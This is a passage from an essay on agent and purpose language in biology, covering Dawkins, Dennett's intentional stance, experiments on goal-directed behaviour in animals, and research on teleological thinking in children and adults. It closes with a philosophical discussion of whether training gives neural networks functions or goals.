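Ågren and Patten admit that the approach can also make people too ready to see conflict. The reasoning that predicts conflict between an animal's mitochondria and the rest of its genes should apply equally to the chloroplasts of plants, but biologists have found hardly any conflict there. They quote Peter Godfrey-Smith, who calls thinking in terms of agents a trap. He grants that it helps in some contexts, but warns that once we imagine little agents with agendas, "it can be hard to stop", even if we know we are using a metaphor.

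The licence answers Charlesworth well, because it keeps the imaginative step and checks it with the kind of model he wants. It answers Midgley much less well, because equations can show that a gene would spread but cannot make general readers take "wants" in the intended sense, and most general readers will never see the equations.

### The selfish elephant

In *Looking at genes through a human lens*, Ågren adds that anthropomorphic thinking is most useful for things that are totally unlike us. Nobody is likely to believe that a molecule has feelings, so there is less danger of taking the comparison literally than there is with an ape, even though an ape is more like us.

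Dawkins had made a similar point in 1981, in a passage his critics seem to have overlooked. He wrote that if he spoke of a "selfish elephant", he would have to be very careful to state, "over and over again", whether he meant the word in its subjective or behavioural sense, because one could make a good case that elephants experience emotions like our own selfishness. He had thought himself safe from misunderstanding when he wrote about genes, since no one could sensibly argue that they have such emotions.

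This is a substantial concession. The elephant and the gene are held to the same definition and the same evidence, but the everyday reading might be true of the elephant, so a reader can't easily tell which claim the writer is making. Dawkins defended his usage by pointing out that all modern biologists who write about the social behaviour of animals use essentially the same definition. But the everyday reading might be true of many of those animals too, so most of the people who follow the convention need the caveat that he thought he could omit. He also conceded that students of animal behaviour may have overdone their insistence on objective definitions of words like "hunger" and "fear", and that they might one day agree with Donald Griffin that the ban on subjective language had become an obsolete straitjacket.

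Hoskin reports in *Dawkins's leap of faith*, a profile in *Prospect*, that Dawkins now thinks Claude, Anthropic's AI model, might be conscious. If he does, the rule he set himself in 1981 would require him to say which sense of "selfish" he meant each time he applied the word to Claude, even if he meant only the behavioural one.

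## 1983 onward: describing animals as agents with goals

In 1981 Dawkins admitted that the word "selfish" needs more care when applied to an elephant than to a gene, because the elephant might have selfish feelings. In *Intentional systems in cognitive ethology* (1983), the philosopher Daniel Dennett encouraged researchers studying animal behaviour to talk about what animals believe and want, provided that this gave them predictions to test. Cognitive ethology is the study of animals' mental lives, especially as they deal with problems in the wild, and people in the field were unsure how much of this language they could use.

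### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do, and he often explained them with a chess computer. Someone who takes the physical stance works out the computer's next move from its circuits, voltages and the laws of physics, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. Someone who takes the design stance predicts the move from the program, assuming that the machine works as its makers intended. Most opponents take the intentional stance. They assume that the computer knows the rules and the position and wants to win, so they expect the move a rational player would make. They can expect it to capture an undefended queen, for example, without having seen its program.

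An ethologist can predict an animal's behavior by assuming that it is rational, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expecting it to do whatever would satisfy those wants if those beliefs were true. Dennett offered this way of describing animals as an interim language until somebody knew how the animal's brain processes information.

His main example was the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. When a vervet sees a leopard it gives a particular call, and the other monkeys run up trees. An ethologist might suppose any of these things about the caller:

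- The leopard frightens it, and the fright makes it call.
- It wants the others to run up trees.
- It wants the others to believe that there is a leopard.

Dennett ranked such hypotheses by "order". The lowest involves no beliefs or desires, the next a desire about what others do, and the one after that a desire about what others believe. The ranking is useful because the hypotheses predict different behavior. A monkey that calls from fright alone should also call when no others are there to hear it. A monkey that wants the others to believe there is a leopard has no reason to call once they have all seen it. Peter Marler and colleagues tested whether listeners matter, and Ristau (1993), in *Cognitive Ethology*, reports that animals signal differently depending on who is present.

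This does not settle the matter, because company might change how frightened the caller is. Heyes (1987), in *Contrasting Approaches to the Legitimation of Intentional Language within Comparative Psychology*, notes that Dennett expected such replies and did not think a single experiment could decide between hypotheses. Dennett therefore added two rules. Ethologists should prefer the lowest order that fits the data, and hypotheses in which the animal is rational. Heyes objects that Dennett never made clear what it means for an animal to be rational.

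Cognitive ethologists tended to group Dennett with Donald Griffin, the zoologist who named their field, but the two made different claims. Griffin thought that many animals, perhaps even ants, think consciously, and that this explains their behaviour. One example that impressed him was caddis fly larvae, which build protective cases from rectangles of leaf. If an experimenter cuts the front off a case, the larva restores the original staggered pattern with pieces shaped differently from the originals. According to Heyes, Griffin would say that an animal has a belief because this is true, while Dennett would say so because it is useful. In Dennett's view, success in predicting an animal's behaviour is no evidence that the animal is conscious.

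Heyes's main complaint applies to both of them. Each accepted that some behaviour does not warrant a description in terms of beliefs and desires, but neither explained how to recognise such behaviour. This matters because people readily apply these descriptions. In a 1940s experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, people who watched a film of moving triangles and circles often attributed intentions to the shapes.

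### Kennedy, McFarland and the case against

The ethologist John Kennedy rejected the whole approach in *The New Anthropomorphism* (1992), arguing that whenever people attribute conscious mental states to animals, they are projecting human traits and going beyond the data. David McFarland, another ethologist, had gone further in 1989 and argued that even human behaviour isn't directed at goals. He thought natural selection had given us a delusion that it is.

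Okasha suggests that McFarland reached this conclusion because he could not see how to reconcile talk of beliefs and desires with neuroscience, and so did not believe in mental representations at all. If McFarland is right, the problem is not specific to animals, because saying "she went to the kitchen to get a sandwich" is as mistaken as attributing a goal to a monkey. Few people will accept that without a better explanation of why she went to the kitchen. And if inner representations do cause much of what people do, it would be surprising if nothing similar happened in animals with closely related brains.

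Kennedy's objection is more reasonable but narrower. It concerns conscious states. Most experimenters have instead tested whether a representation of a goal guides the animal's behaviour, and such a representation need not be conscious. Their results could all be right without showing that any animal consciously intends anything.

### Rats and spoiled rewards

The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed two conditions for calling an action goal-directed in this sense. The first, his goal criterion, is that the action must depend on whether the animal currently wants the outcome. Experimenters usually test this as follows:

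1. A hungry rat learns that pressing a lever delivers a certain food.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenter makes that food less attractive, for instance by letting the rat eat its fill of it or by making the rat ill after eating it.
3. The rat gets the lever back, but pressing it now delivers nothing.

The experimenter withholds the food in step 3 so that the rat can't learn from new experience that pressing the lever produces food it no longer wants. If the rat presses less anyway, it must be combining what it learned about the lever with what it learned later about the food. If it presses as much as before, it is acting from habit.

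*Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* describes a careful version of this test. For 45 minutes before the test, mice could drink either the flavour they had earned by pressing or a different one. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the earned flavour than after drinking the other. Both drinks would have filled them up, so fullness alone does not explain the difference.

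Rats pass this test at some stages of training and fail it at others. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* reports that devaluing the food reduced lever pressing in rats that had had 16 training sessions, but made no difference after two, eight or 31. The result after 31 sessions is the usual one, since repetition turns actions into habits. So "the rat presses the lever to get food" can be false early in training, true of the same rat a little later, and false again after much more training, and someone who only watched the rat press would have no good way to tell.

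Dickinson's second condition, the instrumental criterion, is that the action must depend on what the animal has learned about its effects. If the food starts to depend on a different action, the animal must be able to learn this. *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995) describes a pigeon that failed this criterion. A small light had regularly come on before food arrived, and the pigeon had come to peck at it. The experimenters then cancelled the food whenever the pigeon pecked the light. The pigeon gradually stopped pecking, because the light no longer signalled food. But once it stopped, the food returned, the light became a signal again, and the pigeon resumed pecking and lost the food. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

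Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff had defended the rationality of animals in such experiments. Some chicks kept approaching a food bowl although approaching it usually lost them the food. Allen and Bekoff thought the chicks might still believe that approaching worked, because they got the food about 30 per cent of the time. That is a reasonable explanation for the chicks, but it does not fit the pigeon, which resumed pecking because not pecking had brought it food. If the pigeon had pecked because it believed that pecking produced food, it would have had less reason to peck at that point.

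An animal can also fail a test because the experimenter has misjudged what it knows. Dickinson and Gerard Dawson found that switching rats from hunger to thirst changed how they worked for sugar solution only if the rats had already been given the solution and food pellets while thirsty. An experimenter who didn't know this might have concluded that rats without this experience were acting from habit. Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, makes the general point that behaviour shows what an animal wants only if we already know what it thinks, and vice versa.

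Okasha considers the instrumental criterion too strict. An animal might act on simple beliefs and desires without being able to work out that a different action would now bring the food. He would count behaviour as goal-directed when it is so flexible and complex that no other explanation is feasible, though he admits this criterion is vaguer. Allen (1995), in *Intentionality*, argues that nobody should expect a precise definition at the start. Chemists studied gold by its colour, density and hardness long before they knew about atoms, and revised their idea of it as they compared samples. The comparison is helpful, but chemists could only revise their idea because some samples turned out not to be gold. Heyes and Dickinson are right to insist that experimenters say in advance what result would count against a belief or desire, especially since people tend to see intentions even in sunflowers.

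### Birds with something to protect

Carolyn Ristau tested a goal attribution in wild piping plovers, small shorebirds that lay their eggs in unprotected nests on the ground. When a predator approaches, a parent sometimes drags a wing along the sand and calls loudly, as if injured. Ristau wanted to know whether the bird is trying to lead the intruder away or just reacting by reflex. She proposed three signs of purpose: the bird moves in a direction that would draw the intruder away from the nest, watches whether the intruder is following, and changes its behavior if the intruder isn't.

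Ristau's colleagues played the intruders. In one series of experiments, the birds displayed in only 40 per cent of direct approaches to the nest, and often they kept low and quiet. When they did display, they nearly always moved in a suitable direction. In 44 of the 45 cases that Ristau studied in detail, the bird displayed in front of the person rather than behind. Many birds first went to another spot, and those that flew there always landed closer to the intruder, which an animal trying to escape would not do. While displaying, they often turned their heads sharply to look back. If the person did not follow, more than half of the birds stopped and came nearer again, most of the others carried on or displayed more intensely, and only about one in six gave up.

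These results make a fixed reflex very unlikely, but the plovers could still be following a few separate rules, such as "display where the intruder is facing" and "go back if the gap widens", which selection could have favoured because they draw predators away. Ristau's criteria resemble Nagel's idea of persistence and have the same limit. Meeting them shows that the behaviour adjusts to an end, but not whether the bird represents that end. Ristau placed plovers somewhere on a long continuum between reflexes and the fully conscious, flexible plans that people sometimes have.

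Nicola Clayton, Nathan Emery and Dickinson made the bolder claim that beliefs, desires and memories explain how scrub jays behave, and that explanations without them fail. Scrub jays hide food and steal from one another's stores. They wait to hide food if other birds are watching, and choose places the others can't see. In an experiment published in 2001, Emery and Clayton let jays hide food either alone or in view of another jay, and later recover it in private. Jays that had been watched moved much of their food to new places, but only if they had stolen food before. That is hard to explain as a fixed response to being watched, since the jays that had never stolen were watched too. The role of experience makes the case stronger than the one for the plovers, although somebody may still think of another explanation.

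### What *Portia* remembers

*Portia* is a genus of jumping spider that hunts other spiders. It often reaches them by a detour, even when it must first walk away from the prey and lose sight of it. Before setting out, it seems to study the route. In a 2011 book, the psychologist Louise Barrett used *Portia* to show how easily people mistake simple mechanisms for planning. On her account, the spider reaches its prey by choosing which way to turn at each moment with a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in its field of view. Okasha repeats the example as a clear case of anthropomorphism.

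Later experiments suggest that this is the wrong example. In *The execution of planned detours by spider-eating predators* (2016), Cross and Jackson placed spiders on a tower surrounded by water, which the spiders avoid. From the top, a spider could see two boxes, one containing dead prey, and a roundabout walkway to each. Once it climbed down, it could no longer see any prey, and sometimes it had to pass the wrong walkway to reach the right one. All 15 species tested chose correctly more often than not. *Arthropod Intelligence?* (Cross, Carvell and colleagues, 2020) describes a detour experiment in which the experimenters removed the prey after the spider left the tower. The spiders still took the right walkway in 251 cases and the wrong one in 15. Each spider had a single trial, so none could have learned the answer by trial and error.

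Another experiment had one walkway and sometimes also a direct causeway. In *Portia's capacity to decide whether a detour is necessary*, Cross and Jackson report that 38 of 60 spiders took the walkway when there was no causeway, while 49 of 60 headed straight for the causeway when there was one. When the box held bits of dead leaf instead of prey, none of 49 spiders took the walkway.

A rule about horizontal lines might still explain how a spider on the tower traces a path with its eyes. It can't be the whole explanation, because the spider must retain some information about where the prey was as it climbs down. It may only need to remember which post to walk to, since the spiders followed the walkway once they reached its start. Other experiments suggest that it remembers more. When experimenters hid a prey spider behind a shutter for 90 seconds and swapped it for one of another species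 or colour, *Portia* was less likely to attack, though turning the prey round made no difference.

The spiders also do something close to what Dickinson's instrumental criterion requires. Experimenters put them on an island in a tray of water, where they could leave by leaping or swimming. The experimenters made waves that pushed each spider forward or back, so that only leaping worked for some spiders and only swimming for others. Spiders usually repeated a method that had worked and switched after one that had failed. This does not test the goal criterion, since nobody changed how much the spiders wanted to reach the edge. But it is more than most people would expect from a brain the size of a pinhead, and it suggests that sceptics can be as hasty as enthusiasts if they accept an explanation based on a simple rule without testing it.

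### What the bee "wants"

All these experiments concern how an animal produces its behaviour. Evolutionary biologists often use the same words to explain why the behaviour evolved. A biologist might say, for example, that worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers because they want the queen's offspring to be reared instead. Okasha thinks honeybees' nervous systems are too simple, and their behaviour too rigid, for them to literally want this. The statement is a metaphor for an explanation based on relatedness.

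Workers don't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. A gene in a worker has a one-half chance of having come from her mother, the queen, and in that case a son of the queen has a one-half chance of carrying it. Her relatedness to the queen's sons is therefore 1/4. The corresponding figure is 3/8 for the son of a full sister but only 1/8 for the son of a half-sister, who has a different father. If the queen has mated equally with *k* males, another worker is a full sister with probability 1/*k*, so a worker's average relatedness to other workers' sons is

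3/8 × 1/*k* + 1/8 × (1 − 1/*k*) = 1/8 + 1/(4*k*)

This is less than 1/4 whenever *k* is more than two, and honeybee queens usually mate with ten or more males. With ten mates, the average is 0.15. A gene that makes workers eat one another's eggs, leaving more room for the queen's, can therefore spread without the workers needing to know any of this.

In Mayr's terms, the sentence about what the bee wants gives an ultimate explanation, and a claim about her hormones gives a proximate one. Both can be true, but it is a mistake to treat evidence for one as evidence about the other. A biologist who shows that eating eggs favours the queen's sons has not shown that the bee represents those sons or would look for another way to help them. If workers recognise the queen's eggs by a chemical, an experimenter could get them to rear a worker's egg by putting that chemical on it. People make the reverse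 mistake when they object that a bee "only" obeys her hormones, as if this refuted the explanation from relatedness.

The confusion is easy to make because natural selection makes unthinking behaviour look sensible. Heyes and Dickinson point out that a well-adapted animal's behaviour will seem rational in its natural surroundings whether or not the animal has beliefs and desires. The pigeon's pecking, for example, would look rational anywhere that lights signal food and pecking doesn't cancel the food. Whether to attribute a belief or desire depends on how the individual animal's psychology works, and an experimenter can only find that out by changing the usual connection between actions and results.

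Describing an animal as if it wants something can also misidentify its goal, even when "goal" implies no mental states. A biologist who says that Wright's plankton "want" to avoid being eaten has probably named the function of their swimming, but the goal of the swimming is to stay in constant light.

### When an organism has no single purpose

Biologists can already say that eating eggs has a function, so it isn't obvious what they gain by adding that the bee wants something. Okasha answers that a function belongs to a trait, such as a meerkat's alarm call, while a want belongs to the whole animal, such as the meerkat that wants to warn the others. Biologists who talk about what the whole animal wants are assuming what he calls unity of purpose, meaning that its traits evolved because they contributed to one overall goal, its own fitness.

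Okasha bases the idea on human agency. We can make sense of a person as an agent only if her goals are broadly consistent with one another and her actions tend to further them. Everyone falls short of this sometimes, but if someone fell short badly enough, we could no longer say what she was trying to do. Okasha describes three cases in which an organism falls short in a similar way.

In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry an X chromosome with genes that prevent them from producing any sperm with a Y chromosome. Suppose a normal male would have 100 offspring, 50 of which inherit his X chromosome. If killing the Y-bearing sperm reduces his offspring to 70, all 70 inherit it. He has 30 fewer offspring, but 20 more of them carry his X chromosome. A gene on one of his other chromosomes, which half his offspring inherit, goes from 50 copies to 35. The sperm-killing evolved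 even though it reduces the number of his offspring, unlike his courtship, which evolved because it increases that number.

An ant infected with the liver fluke *Dicrocoelium dendriticum* climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps its jaws to the tip. This makes a sheep more likely to eat the ant, which has to happen for the fluke to complete its life cycle. During the rest of the day, the ant looks for food like other ants. Okasha says it is as if the ant were pursuing two incompatible goals at once.

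The mouse case is hypothetical, though Okasha says it is less far-fetched than it sounds. A gene makes a mother kill any pups that have not inherited it. In a litter of eight, four pups might carry the gene. If two of these carriers would normally survive, but three would survive with less competition for milk, killing the other four pups adds one surviving carrier. If two of the killed pups would otherwise have survived, the mother ends up with three surviving young instead of four. The gene could spread, although selection would favor genes elsewhere in the genome that suppress it. A biologist could explain why the killing evolved, but not by saying that the mother wants to leave more young.

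Okasha compares the fly and the ant to a person with conflicting goals, and the mouse to a person who acts against a goal she has. One could equally say that the fly acts against his own interests, so this distinction seems less important than the fact that in each case a trait spread because it benefited something other than the whole animal.

Statements about function still hold in these cases because each applies to a single trait, which need not cooperate with the animal's other traits or even benefit the animal. Killing Y-bearing sperm has the function of getting more copies of the X chromosome into the next generation, and climbing the grass has the function of getting the fluke into a sheep. But "The fly is trying to have as many offspring as possible" requires the fly's traits to work together toward that goal, and its sperm production does not. Philosophers of psychology make a similar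 distinction between a person and the person's parts. Part of the brain processes visual information, but the person sees the car and jumps out of the way.

These cases are exceptions. Genes in the same body usually gain or lose together, and organisms have evolved ways to suppress conflict between them, such as giving both chromosomes in a pair an equal chance of being passed on. So the assumption of unity is usually close to true, and Okasha concludes that describing an organism as an agent captures a real pattern.

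He does not infer anything about the unity of animals' or people's minds. The biologist Robert Trivers does, at least as a hypothesis. Some genes act differently depending on which parent they came from, and Trivers suggests that the resulting conflict gives people "a paternal self and a maternal self". Okasha calls both this proposal and a similar one by Haig interesting but speculative, and neither endorses nor rejects them. Either could be right, but would need psychological evidence. Genes with conflicting interests might still build a single-minded animal, just as genes with shared interests built a pigeon that keeps pecking even when pecking loses it food.

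### What critics of agent talk can reply

A critic can accept all of this and still prefer to avoid the word "wants". If the important fact is that an animal's traits evolved to serve the same end, a biologist can say so without being taken to describe the animal's mind. She also has to know a lot about the separate traits before she can tell whether they serve the same end. On this view, describing the animal as an agent at best summarizes what biologists have already worked out in terms of function.

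The first point is correct. Okasha defends a claim about whole organisms, which can be stated without psychological words. The second is less convincing, because biologists don't always examine the traits first. They often assume that an animal is acting in its own interests and ask what it stands to gain, as Dennett recommended, and this usually gives them a sensible hypothesis. When no such hypothesis works, as with an ant that stays on a blade of grass where a sheep may eat it, biologists have good reason to look for a parasite.

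## 1999 onward: how purpose language affects readers and students

Midgley charged that *The Selfish Gene* misled its readers, but neither she nor Dawkins had measured what readers took from it. Psychologists and education researchers have since gathered a lot of evidence about purpose explanations, but most of it concerns people's existing tendency to see purpose in things. Children, for example, are willing to say that rocks are pointy for a purpose. This tendency could lead readers to take biologists' purpose language too literally, but finding out what the language itself does requires varying the wording and comparing the results.

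### Why children think rocks are pointy

In *Why Are Rocks Pointy?*, the developmental psychologist Kelemen (1999) showed 48 American schoolchildren, aged about seven, eight or ten, and 16 undergraduates pictures of extinct animals and of things found where they lived. One pair showed a pointy rock and *Cryptoclidus*, a long-necked swimming reptile. Kelemen asked why the rocks were so pointy and offered two answers. The physical answer was that bits of stuff had piled up for a long time. For half the participants, the purpose answer was that the points stopped animals from sitting on the rocks and smashing them. For the other half, it was that animals could scratch themselves on the points when they got itchy.

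The seven-year-olds chose the purpose answer for the rocks, ponds, sand and stones 71 per cent of the time, the eight-year-olds 75 per cent, the ten-year-olds 57 per cent and the adults 11 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the ten-year-olds' overall figure is not far from chance. But they chose purpose answers more often when these were about usefulness to animals (69 per cent) than when they were about the object's own good (44 per cent).

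The adults chose the purpose answer 81 per cent of the time when the question was about an animal's body and the purpose served the animal itself, such as a long neck for grabbing fish. But they usually rejected purposes such as holding up friends who were tired from swimming, which the children accepted more than half the time.

Kelemen called children's readiness to explain things by purpose "promiscuous teleology". Frank Keil had argued earlier that children are selective about such explanations, because second graders in his study preferred a purpose explanation for a plant's green colour and a physical one for an emerald's. But Kelemen objected that Keil's purpose explanation, that being green "helps there be more of them", used the kind of phrase people mostly apply to living things.

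The British children in Kelemen (2003) showed the same broad tendency as the American ones. Kelemen and Evelyn Rosset concluded in 2009 that the tendency does not come straightforwardly from what parents say. For *Why Things Happen* (2005), Kelemen, Callanan and colleagues had interviewed mothers of Mexican descent over two weeks about their preschool children's questions and their own answers. Kelemen suggests that children learn very early that people act towards goals, see them use all sorts of objects, and assume that the objects exist for those uses.

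### Changing the question

Some of the early evidence came from asking children what things are "for". Preschoolers told Kelemen that mountain peaks are "to climb". The word "for" suggests a purpose, and a child who wants to please the interviewer will supply one. Kelemen saw this problem, which is partly why she offered pairs of answers in the rock study. Halls, Ainsworth and Oliver (2018) reply in *Young children's impressionable use of teleology* that a choice between two answers shows only which one a child prefers, or dislikes less.

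Sixty-six children aged five to eight each answered both open and leading questions about ten natural phenomena, such as snow, clouds and night. They gave significantly fewer purpose answers to the open questions. Differences between children can't explain this result, because every child answered both kinds. Wording clearly affects what children say in an interview, and some of the earlier figures probably overestimate how often children explain nature by purpose unprompted.

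A child who says that snow is for making snowmen may think that somebody designed it for that, or may only be mentioning what people do with it. Psychologists proposed the second reading in 2013 but gave no count of how often children mean it. Kostas Kampourakis and colleagues found in 2012 that children aged five to eight gave few purpose explanations for natural objects, and fewer as they got older. But the researchers asked about only two such objects, which Halls and colleagues think is too few to represent the category.

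Kelemen had also tried to discourage children from giving purpose answers. Before questioning a new group, she explained how water vapour rises, cools and forms clouds, without mentioning any purpose, and asked the children to think like scientists. Only the ten-year-olds moved away from purpose answers. The younger children may have missed the connection between an explanation about clouds and questions about rocks and animals. Still, this is some evidence that a few minutes of careful wording does little to change how young children explain things.

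### Adults in a hurry

In 2009, Kelemen and Rosset tested whether educated adults still find purpose explanations of rocks and rivers natural, even if their knowledge leads them to reject these explanations when they have time to think. They showed adults a series of statements, for only 3.2 seconds each in the fastest condition, and found that people in a hurry accepted more of the unwarranted purpose statements.

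Kelemen, Joshua Rottman and Rebecca Seston then tested physical scientists at leading American universities, in *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies* (2013). Time pressure raised the scientists' acceptance of the purpose statements by about 14 percentage points and lowered their accuracy on the control statements by only about 3. They accepted fewer purpose statements than undergraduates did, but about as many as humanities scholars. This suggests that long education reduces the tendency to accept such statements and that specializing in science adds little. Rottman and a team working in China (2017), where religious and philosophical traditions are very different, found gaps of 14 and 6 points.

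Roberts, Handley and Polito (2022), in *Does speeded decision-making reveal tacit teleological tendencies?*, gave good reasons to doubt that these experiments uncover a hidden belief. Earlier researchers had combined true and false control statements. Roberts and colleagues separated them, so that they could compare purpose statements such as "The Earth has a moon in order to control the tides" with plainly false ones such as "Houses have doorbells in order to make dogs bark". In their first experiment 273 people took part online, and 200 met the usual standards of accuracy and speed. On average, those 200 accepted the following shares of the statements:

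| | No time limit | 3.2 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose statements about nature | 38% | 55% |
| Plainly false statements | 5% | 14% |

When people were hurried, their acceptance of the purpose statements rose by more percentage points than their acceptance of the plainly false statements. But Roberts and colleagues compared the increases relative to how much people's answers varied, and by that measure acceptance of the false statements rose more. The odds of acceptance also rose more for the false statements, roughly tripling, while those for the purpose statements roughly doubled. So hurrying people seems to make them accept false statements in general. A second experiment, with Australian students, gave similar results.

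If people have to overcome a first impulse to reject a purpose statement, rejecting one should also take longer than accepting one. People with no time limit took an average of 4.5 seconds to reject one and 4.4 seconds to accept one, a difference that could easily be chance.

They also point out that the usual standards excluded 62 people from the hurried group and only 11 from the other, but this criticism is less damaging. The excluded people did worse on trick questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer, and people who do badly on those questions tend to accept more purpose statements. Excluding them would therefore make the effect of hurrying look smaller than it was.

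People with no time limit accepted 38 per cent of the purpose statements and only 5 per cent of the plainly false ones, which is harder to explain away. Purpose statements about nature are evidently easy to accept, whatever people's underlying beliefs. Some participants may have read "in order to" loosely, since the moon, for example, does largely cause the tides.

### Students who explain traits by need

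A population of bacteria usually becomes resistant to an antibiotic because a few of its members already are. Out of a million bacteria, perhaps ten have chance mutations that make them resistant. The drug kills the others, and the ten multiply until nearly the whole population is resistant. A student might say that the bacteria became resistant because they needed to survive the drug, but that need didn't make any of them resistant. If none had been resistant at the start, the population might have died out.

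Students and teachers in biology classrooms often explain traits by what an organism needs. In *Teleology's long shadow*, Werth and Allchin (2020) collected examples from students' misconceptions and teachers' unguarded talk, such as the claims that plants produce nectar because they need pollinators and develop fruit because their seeds need dispersal. Kampourakis has called teleology "the most important obstacle to understanding evolution".

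A student who uses a purpose sentence has not necessarily made this mistake. "An eagle's wings are for flying" can be a true statement of a selected-effect function. Halls and colleagues distinguish such explanations from explanations by design. A child may think that a rhino's horn serves a purpose and that somebody made it for that purpose, and only the second idea is wrong. In 1998 the education researchers Zohar and Ginossar reported that high-school students can use purpose explanations as a customary way of describing things in biology without losing scientific rigour. To find out what a student means, a teacher has to ask a further question, such as how the first resistant bacteria came to be resistant.

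Biologists' wording can't be the main source of the general tendency to explain nature by purpose. The seven- and eight-year-olds in Kelemen's study had received no formal lessons in physical science, and few had received any in biology. Casler and Kelemen (2008), in *Developmental Continuity in Teleo-Functional Explanation*, found that Romani adults in Romania with little schooling were more inclined to accept purpose explanations of nature than those with a lot. So the people most inclined to accept these explanations have probably read the least biology.

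Biologists' language could still strengthen people's tendency to accept purposes, or make it harder to correct. A researcher could test this by giving two groups of students the same account of antibiotic resistance, adding phrases like "in order to survive" to one group's version, and then asking both groups how another trait evolved. The studies by Kelemen, Halls, Roberts and their colleagues had other aims. They found that people readily accept purposes, which makes it plausible that purpose language misleads readers but doesn't show that it does.

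### Avoiding purpose language or translating it

The plant scientist David Hanke wants biologists to give up purpose language altogether. Halls and colleagues quote him calling it "lazy and wrong" and "a straitjacket for the mind". Under a ban, teachers couldn't say what the heart is for, and would lose a true and useful explanation. A ban also wouldn't remove the tendency to think in terms of purpose that children bring to school.

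Werth and Allchin are nearly as worried as Hanke, and they think the problem extends well beyond evolution. Teachers, for example, describe hormones as messengers that travel to their targets, but hormones drift through the blood and bump into cells until they reach one with a matching receptor. Werth and Allchin mainly fear that people will infer what ought to happen from what nature does. For example, forest managers long treated fires as a disturbance of nature's proper balance, and promoters of the "Paleo" diet told people to eat what humans were supposedly intended to eat.

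These examples show that people make this inference, but not that biologists' vocabulary leads them to it. Werth and Allchin also define teleology as involving intention or a standard of how things should be, so by their definition teleological language is bound to mislead. A selected-effect function does not imply that anything ought to happen. When a liver fluke makes an ant climb a blade of grass, the climbing has a function, but nobody concludes that ants ought to be eaten by sheep. Werth and Allchin also seem unsure how much the language harms science itself. They write that it compromises no credible research, shortly after blaming the idea of a "normal" body temperature for centuries of misunderstanding about fever.

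Despite all this, they advise against trying to eliminate purpose language. They want teachers to stop when a student uses it, point it out, discuss why it comes so naturally, and compare it with an explanation that doesn't refer to purpose. They also recommend teaching awkward cases, such as flightless birds and blind cave fish that still have eyes, because these make it harder to think that somebody planned the result.

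Zohar and Ginossar's work supports a similar policy of allowing purpose language and teaching students to translate it. For example, students would translate "plants make nectar to attract pollinators" as "plants that made more nectar had more visits from pollinators and left more offspring, which inherited the trait". Students who can make this translation can safely use the original sentence, but those who have only learned to avoid it may still believe that the plants responded to a need.

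Translating purpose language looks like a better policy than avoiding it, but the case for translation rests more on this kind of reasoning than on comparisons between classes. Researchers have catalogued children's purpose explanations more often than they have tried to change them. Halls, Ainsworth and Oliver describe one attempt in *Using dialogic interventions to decrease children’s use of inappropriate teleological explanations*. They built classroom discussions around cartoons on topics such as snow, beginning with 54 children aged five to seven. A similar study could teach evolution to one class without purpose language and to another with translation, then compare how well the two classes explain a new case.

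### Whether prose can do without purpose

In *Evolution Isn't Teleological, Writing About it Is* (2024), Freestone argues that banning purpose language is futile. Hanke objected to Dawkins writing that certain cells "need" to preserve the whole genome and that there may be a "reason" why others keep it too. The same objection would apply to nearly every biology textbook.

Freestone thinks grammar is partly responsible. A typical English sentence has a subject that does something to an object, and readers tend to treat the subject as an agent. Nobody worries about "water finds the path of least resistance", but people do worry about "natural selection finds the fittest organisms", because readers are quicker to suspect a real agent when the subject is life. Stories add to the problem because a writer who covers millions of years in a page has to leave out most of the causes, and readers fill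 the gaps by assuming that somebody planned what happened.

The philosopher Alex Rosenberg tried to describe an ant colony without phrases like "in order to" and admitted he had not entirely succeeded. He also replaced "natural selection" with "environmental filtration", because "selection" suggests someone who selects.

This is a good argument against trying to remove every trace of purpose, but Freestone takes it too far. One of Freestone's four kinds of teleology is so broad that it includes even the prediction that the universe will eventually run down, so naturally nobody can avoid it. Freestone also calls Dawkins's statement that some genes "become more numerous" passive. It is active, but its subject doesn't act on anything or aim at anything, so English can describe evolution without suggesting an agent. Writers can't prevent every misreading, but they can often replace "the bacteria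 developed resistance in order to survive" with "the resistant bacteria survived", which is shorter and no harder to read.

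## 2022 onward: functions and goals in trained neural networks

Training turns a neural network with random weights into one that can label photographs or write working programs. If past selection gives the heart a function, training might give functions to the parts of a network, and perhaps a goal to the whole network.

The philosopher Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that training can do both, but that only some kinds of training produce goals. He begins by matching training to natural selection. In both processes, something with changeable features takes in inputs from an environment and produces outputs, and the resulting feedback determines which features last. The match looks like this in detail:

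| | Natural selection | Training |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | A population of organisms | One network |
| What varies | Inherited traits | The values of the weights |
| Feedback | Survival and reproduction | A penalty or a reward |
| What lasts | Traits whose bearers leave more offspring | Combinations of weights that lower the penalty or raise the reward |
| Copying | Genes pass to each new generation | None needed |

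### One network and no rivals

The last row matters because many definitions of function mention copying or competition. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight, *w*. For an input of 2 the right answer is 6, so *w* should be 3, but it starts at 1. The network therefore outputs 2, and the penalty, the squared error, is 16. Selection could reduce the penalty only if there were many such networks with different weights, and those with better weights left more copies.

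Gradient descent works on a single network. At *w* = 1, the slope of the penalty is −16, so the penalty falls as *w* rises. With a step size of 0.1, the training program raises *w* by 1.6, to 2.6. The output becomes 5.2 and the penalty drops to 0.64. The program reached this lower penalty without comparing the network to any others or trying a worse weight.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, say the crucial difference between evolution and training is that mutations are random, while training moves weights in the direction that lowers the penalty. They don't think this difference matters for theories based on function, because in both cases optimization sets a standard for what counts as working normally.

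This is mostly right, but it depends on how we define function. The value 2.6 cannot have appeared because of its effects, since the network had never had it before. A weight's effects can only explain why it stays. If some arrangement of weights forms early in training and is still there a million steps later because changing it would have raised the penalty, it has a function by Godfrey-Smith's definition, which depends only on why selection has recently maintained a trait. But surviving training doesn't show that something has a function, since a weight that makes no difference to the penalty has a slope of zero and may also stay where it is.

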